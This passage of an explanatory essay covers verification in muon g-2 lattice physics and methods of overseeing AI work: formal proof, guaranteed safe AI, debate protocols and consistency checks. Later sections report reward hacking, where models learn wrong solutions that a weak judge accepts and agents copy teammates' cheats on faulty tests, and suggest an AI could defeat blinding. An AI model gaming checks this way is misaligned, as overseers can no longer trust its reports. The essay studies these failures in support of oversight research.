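| CMD-3 (Siberia) | 1.3σ |

### The reference prediction changes

CMD-3 published its measurement in 2023. In the Theory Initiative's White Paper, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) concluded that the experiments now disagreed too much for any average to be meaningful, and that there were no scientific grounds for discarding any of them. They switched to an average of lattice results for the main contribution, which raised the predicted magnetic moment to 11,659,203.3 ± 6.2.

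Fermilab's final measurement came out days later in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025). Its precision is 127 parts per billion, or about 1.5 in these units. The average of all measurements, which Fermilab's dominates, is 3.8 ± 6.3 above the White Paper's prediction. The two agree, but the prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement, so an unknown particle that added five units would still go unnoticed.

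Boccaletti and colleagues' value is more precise, at 715.1 ± 3.4. According to CNRS's *Reconciling the Standard Model with the muon anomaly*, it appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 2026. The group used lattice simulation for t up to 2.8 fm and collision data above that, where the simulation is noisiest. The region above 2.8 fm provides less than 5% of the total and depends mainly on low energies, where the experiments agree. The resulting prediction differs from the measurement by 0.5σ. The new value is 7.6 (1.5σ) higher than BMW's 2020 value, a difference that could easily be chance.

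The White Paper still used collision data for some smaller corrections. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated the largest of these and found that it differs by 4.6σ from collision-data values that leave out CMD-3. Their calculation uses the same kind of electromagnetic-current data as the main contribution, weighted differently, so the result is weaker evidence than a 4.6σ difference from an independent calculation would be.

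Nobody has explained why CMD-3 disagrees with the older experiments, including its own predecessor. A panel of experts questioned the team about every aspect of the analysis and found no problems. The team had counted its pion pairs in three ways, which agreed within 0.2%. It had also measured how many more pions fly forwards than backwards, and found a 1% deviation from the standard formula. The formula was at fault, because a better model of the pion matched the data, as did a second theoretical calculation once physicists had corrected a mistake in it.

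Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* reports that preliminary data from the other detector at the Siberian collider seem to match CMD-3, while a 2023 analysis of BaBar data supports the older rate. The disagreement could be due to an overlooked detail in some of the experiments or, less probably, unknown particles that affect the collisions. 4gravitons' *Why Solving the Muon Puzzle Doesn’t Solve the Puzzle* (2025) argues that physicists still have whatever reasons they had for trusting the old method. If the stated error bars were wrong, finding out why matters more than the muon result, because physicists estimate errors in similar ways elsewhere.

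### Blinding

Everyone who worked on this contribution knew that a value near 693 would agree with the collision data and that a value more than 20 units higher would agree with the muon experiment. An analyst has to make many choices, such as which grids to leave out of a fit. People tend to search for mistakes when an answer looks wrong and stop when it looks right, which can push the result towards the expected value even if every choice is defensible.

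Blinding prevents this by hiding the answer until the choices are final. *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2* (2024) describes how RBC/UKQCD did it:

1. A script multiplied the data by secret factors, different for each of five analysis groups. Nobody saw the factors.
2. Four groups each did the full analysis, and the fifth concentrated on cross-checks.
3. When two groups were ready, they met and examined each other's methods. They then removed the difference between their factors, so they could compare results without learning the true value.
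4. After these comparisons, the collaboration agreed on a single procedure and applied it to data that were still blinded.
5. At a joint meeting on 19 July 2024, they removed the remaining factor.

Suppose the true answer is 700, and the factors multiply one group's answer by 1.05 and another's by 0.97. The first group sees 735 and the second 679. In the third step they learn only the ratio of the factors, 1.05/0.97, and the first group divides its 735 by this to get 679. If the second group had got 690, both would know that someone had made a mistake, but not which answer was closer to the experiment, so they would have to examine the methods to find the mistake.

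BMW used a separate factor for each window, and at least two groups carried out each analysis. At the end, a script removed the factors and put the results straight into the paper.

Blinding doesn't catch ordinary mistakes, because a wrong formula gives a wrong answer even when the result is hidden. Blinding also assumes that the analysts want it to work. Most of BMW's configurations came from its 2020 calculation, so somebody determined to work out a blinding factor could probably have done so by comparing old and new results. An AI system rewarded for reaching a particular value might do the same unless it had no access to the old results.

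Blinding also does not protect choices that people make after unblinding. After releasing a first version of its new result, BMW changed how it converts grid units into femtometres. It had used the mass of the omega baryon, but the simulations might not have separated this particle cleanly from other states, so it switched to the decay rate of the pion. Stokes and colleagues report that the group blinded this new analysis too, and that its result agreed with the old one.

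### FLAG's quality criteria

Most physicists who use lattice results can't judge the simulations themselves. The Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), an international panel of lattice physicists, does this for them in regular reviews. It publishes its criteria, and rates each calculation separately on each one. These are the main conditions in its 2024 review:

| | Top rating | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
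| Grid spacing | At least three spacings, two of them below 0.1 fm | At least two spacings, one of them below 0.1 fm |
| Range of spacings (largest divided by smallest, squared) | At least 2 | At least 1.4 |
| Mass of the lightest simulated pion (the real one is about 135 MeV) | Below 200 MeV | Up to 400 MeV |
| Box size | (M/200)² × e^(4 − ML) below 1, or at least three sizes | The same with 3 instead of 4, or at least two sizes |

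M is the mass of the lightest simulated pion in MeV, and L is the width of the box. Their product, ML, is dimensionless in natural units. FLAG also rates the conversion to standard definitions, which in some calculations requires matching factors like Lundstrum's.

FLAG excludes any calculation that fails even one criterion from its averages, however small the calculation's stated error. If two calculations use the same configurations, FLAG treats their statistical errors as completely correlated, so the average doesn't count the same evidence twice. If results disagree by more than their errors allow, FLAG increases the error of the average.

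The criteria are general, so a calculation can pass them and still have a large error for a particular quantity. FLAG doesn't average the muon contribution, but its box-size rule can still be applied. BMW's standard box is about 6.3 fm wide, which makes ML about 4.3 for a pion of the real mass. The formula gives about 0.34, which easily earns the top rating. Yet the finite box caused an error of 13.5 in BMW's 2017 result, almost as large as the later gap between the lattice and the collision data. The muon contribution is unusually sensitive to box size, so in 2020 the group ran extra simulations in a box 11 fm wide.

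### Using AI proposals without trusting them

Finer grids are harder to sample. A standard program makes each configuration by changing the last one, so successive configurations are very similar, and the program can stay within one family of configurations for a long time. A learned model could instead propose a completely new configuration at each step. The model will only approximate the correct probabilities, but an accept-or-reject rule can correct for this exactly. Standard lattice programs already use such a rule to correct small numerical errors.

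Let p(x) be the correct probability of configuration x, and q(x) the probability that the model proposes it. If the program is at x and the model proposes x′, the program accepts with probability

min(1, p(x′)q(x) / (p(x)q(x′))).

If the algorithm rejects the proposal, it counts x again. It uses only the ratio of p(x′) to p(x), so it works even though nobody can calculate the probabilities themselves.

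Suppose there are only two states, A and B, with correct probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the model proposes each half the time:

- From A, the program accepts a move to B with probability (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.25.
- From B, the same formula gives 4 for a move to A, so the program always accepts.
- At each step it therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and from B to A with probability 0.5.

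If 80% of many runs are in A and the other 20% are in B, then 10% of all the runs move from A to B (0.8 × 0.125) and 10% move from B to A (0.2 × 0.5), so the proportions stay correct even though the model's proposals were badly wrong.

The rule reaches those proportions gradually. If half the runs start in A, the share in A is 68.75% after one step, about 75.8% after two and 78.4% after three. It takes longer with a worse model. A model for a realistic grid has to be extremely accurate, because small errors multiply. If q is wrong by 1% at each of 1,000 points, always in the same direction, the ratio for the whole configuration is wrong by a factor of about 21,000, and the program may reject nearly every proposal.

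The program also has to use the true value of q, so physicists have to trust the code that calculates the model's probabilities even if they don't trust the model. Suppose the model proposes B only 20% of the time, but the program uses 0.5 for both states. It then moves from A to B with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and back with probability 0.8, so it ends up in B about 6% of the time instead of the correct 20%.

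A more serious problem arises when the model almost never proposes an important region. Suppose it proposes B once in 1,000 steps. The rule still gives the right proportions eventually, because once the program reaches B it stays there for about 250 steps on average. But a run of 500 steps that starts in A has about a 61% chance of never reaching B. Every proposal in such a run is accepted and the results show no variation, so the run looks excellent. If the model never proposes B, even an infinite run won't reach it.

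More runs with the same model help only if they are long enough in total to reach B, because they all share the model's tendency to miss it. Starting some runs in B would reveal the problem quickly, but this requires knowing that B exists. Symmetry can sometimes reveal a sampling problem too. Many families of gluon configurations come in equally likely mirror-image pairs, so a long run that finds far more of one than the other is sampling incorrectly, although a run that misses both would still pass this test.

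## Using these checks to oversee AI systems

Lattice physicists have an exact rule for accepting or rejecting each proposal from a model, so they can use a model they don't trust. Most of the work people give to AI systems has no such rule. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people judge AI work that they couldn't judge unaided. Several of the methods they propose adapt checks that mathematicians and physicists already use.

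### Checking the question instead of the answer

The most direct approach is to make the AI system prove its answer formally. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends having a verifier check the answer and a person check the question. Miranda's colleagues worried that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the result and trust it. Miranda replies that with a formal proof, people only have to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions.

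How much reading this saves depends on the length of the statement, which is about 20 lines for the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised versions but about 5,600 for the classification of finite simple groups.

The same division of labour works for software, where the statement is a specification of what the program should do. For most programs, the proof used to take too much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann expects AI to reduce this work enough to make such proofs practical for ordinary software, which would leave the specification as the main difficulty.

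Even simple specifications can be incomplete. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. This seems much too optimistic as a basis for oversight. Even if somebody wrote a formal definition of a good relationship, other people would still have to read it and agree that it was right, and a proof assistant can't check that for them.

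### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal proof from an AI system's outputs to their effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

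For a system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to each command, and the specification might limit the yearly risk of a blackout. The world model is necessary because the harm comes from a command's effect on the grid. Similarly, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on the user's situation, and people also disagree about what counts as harm.

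In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that formal verification against a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that formal verification needs a complete set of rules to reason from, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one.

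Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and replied that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even if the proof is flawless, an error rate of 0.1% per step lowers the guaranteed probability of safety to about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

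Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this doesn't show that people could understand such a model well enough to trust it. They acknowledge this difficulty, especially for models of human behaviour, and suggest that the model could allow a range of behaviour for each person and that the proof should hold for everything in the range. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the proof harder to find.

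Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this work since 2024. It initially hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on this has become less likely. General AI models had also improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. It now focuses first on cybersecurity, and one candidate project is a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

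This goal is much more modest and more realistic. A firewall's job is far easier to specify than "avoid harm". The programme also plans to use certificates for physical systems. For example, finding a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls until a machine stops can be enough to prove that a controller will bring the machine to rest. An AI system can do the difficult search for such a quantity, and a small, trusted program can check the result. But Ammann expects that as verification grows, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and part of the programme aims to help people review these.

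### Following a dispute down to one step

People who can't write a complete specification may still be able to judge a narrow factual dispute. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. The idea is related to interactive proofs, which let a weak checker test a powerful prover's claims.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large change to a piece of software. One AI system writes the code and the other looks for flaws:

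1. The critic claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step to show that the result is right.
3. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a software library.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company is running a different version of the library.

The judge can settle the matter by looking up the version number, without having to understand the rest of the code.

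In theory, the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple steps, each combining two true-or-false values into a third. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts them all or points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with a billion steps, that is about 33 binary digits, 30 for the location and three for the values.

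Debate between two AI systems works because one debater can find the other's mistake. Irving's original proposal assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. In its version, the honest debater can win without much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the problem grows. If an AI system drafted a long contract, for example, a person would have to examine only a few sentences.

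However, the debater must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. For the contract, this might mean justifying every clause. An AI system trained on millions of contracts may correctly identify a clause as sound but be unable to give such an argument.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

To avoid writing everything out, the debaters can divide a claim into smaller claims, choose one to dispute, divide that one, and so on. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong, but in which neither can find the mistake. Such an argument looks very much like an honest one to the judge.

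A simplified version of their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that isn't prime but that nobody has managed to factor. The dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors, so can't choose which to attack.

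Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge. In debates between people, though, they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten of them has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because an honest argument can be just as long.

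Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes what the second debater has to do:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a probability that she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person can judge it.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the RSA example, he could give each of the two claims a 50% probability, and Alice would have to show that one of these probabilities was wrong. She can't do this reliably without knowing more about the factors than Bob does, so her obfuscation no longer helps her.

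But Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it is too delicate. Suppose her conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. His estimates imply only about a 37% chance that all the claims are true, even though each estimate is almost right. Alice can win only if she finds a more robust, or "stable", argument. If there isn't one, the protocol rejects her claim, which errs on the side of safety.

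An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how the paper defined stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error. The researchers had formalised one of their main theorems for the 2023 protocol in Lean.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Bob can either choose one of Alice's smaller claims to dispute or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose that people would accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject were correct and supported it:

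- Alice says that 66 papers support it. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false claim. After ten such picks, the chance is about 95%.
- Alice says that 50 papers support it. Now a single false claim could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. He objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

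Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would probably make Bob's strategy harder to train. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

Debate of this kind is better suited to empirical evidence, where many partly reliable sources support a conclusion, than to a mathematical proof, which one wrong line can invalidate. A kernel avoids this problem by checking every line, which is possible because each step has an exact rule. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops another approach, in which a single AI system convinces the judge without an opponent.

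### Whether debate helps real judges

The theorems assume that the judge answers narrow questions correctly and that the debaters play well. Experiments with people and current models have had mixed results.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy didn't improve.

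This is encouraging, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers designed the study so that about half the participants would begin with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one. Debate seems to have corrected some mistakes, but it left more than 40% of people with the wrong answer. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

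The results for AI judges were less consistent. In one comparison, accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from about 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could have been due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five combinations they tried, the critic helped by making the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution.

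In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without investigating it. Five combinations are too few to establish that critiques help only under the first set of conditions, but it is plausible. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique, similar to a referee's report for a journal.

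### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Physicists can reject a calculation if its result depends on an arbitrary convention, even when they don't know the right result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied the same idea to AI systems in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023).

Their clearest case was chess, where programs had long been better than any human. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. The researchers tested this on 200,000 random positions. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of them, and by more than 0.5 in roughly 180 (0.09%). In each of those 180, a beginner could tell that Leela had made a mistake, though not which of its ratings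 was wrong.

Such errors became rarer as the program got stronger. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced them by a factor of three to seven. But testing that deliberately looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large errors as random testing did.

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by two language models of the time. The table shows how often the models broke each rule by a wide margin. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite.

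| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| The probabilities of two related events satisfy Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated the errors it targeted but didn't reduce the others, so a good score on one rule was little evidence of general consistency.

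In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Half of its predictions of no violation were reversed when the fact it weighted most heavily was reworded.

These models are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more general measure, based on how much money someone could make by betting against a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A gambler could sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays a dollar if that party wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most one dollar. Paleka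 and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known.

That correlation may not hold if developers train models to be consistent. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies all three rules in the table, but its forecasts are worthless. Asking about each contestant in a three-way race would expose it, since its probabilities would add up to 150%, but a slightly more sophisticated forecaster could pass that test too without using any information about the world.

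### When a system trains against the check

Training an AI system to pass a check also rewards wrong answers that the check misses, as Meituan found with its proof-writing model. This effect is strongest on difficult tasks.

Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model gets 20% of its answers right, about 4% of the answers that pass are wrong, and training mostly rewards right answers. Now suppose the model faces much harder problems and solves only one in a thousand. The check is exactly as accurate as before, but about 1% of the model's answers are wrong and still pass, while 0.1% are right and pass. Roughly ten out of every eleven rewarded answers are therefore wrong, and training will mostly strengthen whatever produced the wrong answers.

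Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its solution to be right. They used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy. After a while, its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

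They then added a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer fell after its peak. Peak accuracy rose slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half the gap.

The stability is probably more important than the two extra points. Without the correct answers, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall and when to stop. But the critic trains against the judge too, and in early experiments it came to win almost every debate until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Kenton and colleagues think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this.

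This problem is worst when a result can pass the check without doing the job well. It hardly arises in the search for master integrals, where any set that passes the exact test is what the physicists wanted. Formal proofs come close to this, because the kernel is meant to accept only proofs that cover every case, not just the cases somebody thought to test. But kernels can have bugs, and a model can satisfy a careless specification with a useless program. An AI judge's approval is a much less reliable sign that the job was done well.

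Developers can also hold back a check and never train on it, much as Lundstrum's collaborator did the same calculation separately. But the check gradually loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between models. Training 20 versions and keeping the one that does best on the check also selects for passing it, though more slowly than training on it would.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

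Agents can learn to cheat from each other without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six commercial models. Each programming problem had one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test.

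When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated.

Part of the reason seems to be that the agents treated acceptance as permission. Vaid showed other agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record added that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The agents could also learn a working method from the cheat, which may be why many copied it even after it was rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated.

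These experiments suggest that what other agents see after a check matters, as well as how many bad results the check stops. Removing rejected work from the shared record might do more good than labelling it, although Vaid didn't test this. Warnings from honest agents helped. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

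This finding also affects independent recomputation. Language models already share many errors because they are trained similarly, and agents that can read each other's work may share even more. Anyone who wants a second agent to confirm a result should hide the first agent's work from it, as the lattice groups did when they blinded their analyses.

The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Behaviour also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but no agent cheated on the second.

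### Which work admits which check

People who want to rely on an AI system's work can start by asking what kind of check it allows.

| Kind of work | Best checks available | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, and code with a specification | Formal proof, certificates | A statement or specification that isn't what people meant |
| Quantitative science | Recomputation, consistency constraints, comparison with results the system hasn't seen | Shared errors, and errors that satisfy the constraints |
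| Forecasts | Consistency now, outcomes later | Forecasts that are consistent but wrong |
| Research judgement and policy advice | Critiques, debate, expert reading | Persuasive arguments with flaws that nobody finds |

AI tasks don't divide sharply into easy and hard to check. Li and colleagues describe an AI agent doing a quantitative social science study. Its arithmetic is easy to check, but it also makes many choices that could reasonably have gone another way. It might calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and report only the most surprising one. Every number in the paper could be correct, and another team that repeated the published analysis would get the same result. To catch this, someone would need a record of everything the agent tried.

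Forecasts can eventually be checked against the outcome, but it may come too late to be useful, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability such as 70% was right. Fluri and colleagues also point out that a forecast can change what happens. If an AI system predicts that a project will fail and the company cancels it, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

The main objection to relying on any of these methods is that the most consequential work is in the last row. Nobody has a formal statement of questions such as which research direction is most promising or whether a government should change its pension system. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to verify. Experts are often right to be 90% confident of something but can't write out an argument that a layperson could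 check step by step, because their confidence comes from experience. Similarly, an AI system may have learned far more from its training data than an expert learns from experience.

The best reply is that people can make parts of such work checkable. Suppose an AI system advises a city to build a flood barrier:

- Engineers can specify what the barrier's control software must do, and the system can prove that the software does it.
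- A second team can recompute the flood simulation with different code. They can also test whether the simulation ever creates or loses water, which no correct simulation can do.
- The city can test the storm forecasts for consistency and score the short-term ones as the outcomes come in.
- A critic can look for weak points in the argument, and people can look up the sources it disputes.

At least two questions remain that none of these checks can settle. One is whether protecting the district is worth the money and the disruption to residents. Ammann treats choices about acceptable risk as a matter for the people they affect, and the British programme includes research on how to consult them. The other is whether the system left out a better option. A critic might notice an omission, but checking what the system wrote can't rule one out.

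Checking the parts is therefore most useful when the conclusion depends mainly on them. If the case for the barrier rests on the flood simulation, recomputing the simulation is a serious test of the advice. If the case rests on a guess about where people will want to live in 50 years, verifying the control software adds almost no support. Verification may even do harm by making the whole proposal look more reliable, just as a Lean file that proves only a corollary can make a paper's main theorem look verified.

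Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on. As a partial remedy, an AI system could attach a similar list to its advice, with every assumption that nobody has checked. No kernel could guarantee that this list was complete, but it would at least give the city's experts a place to start checking.
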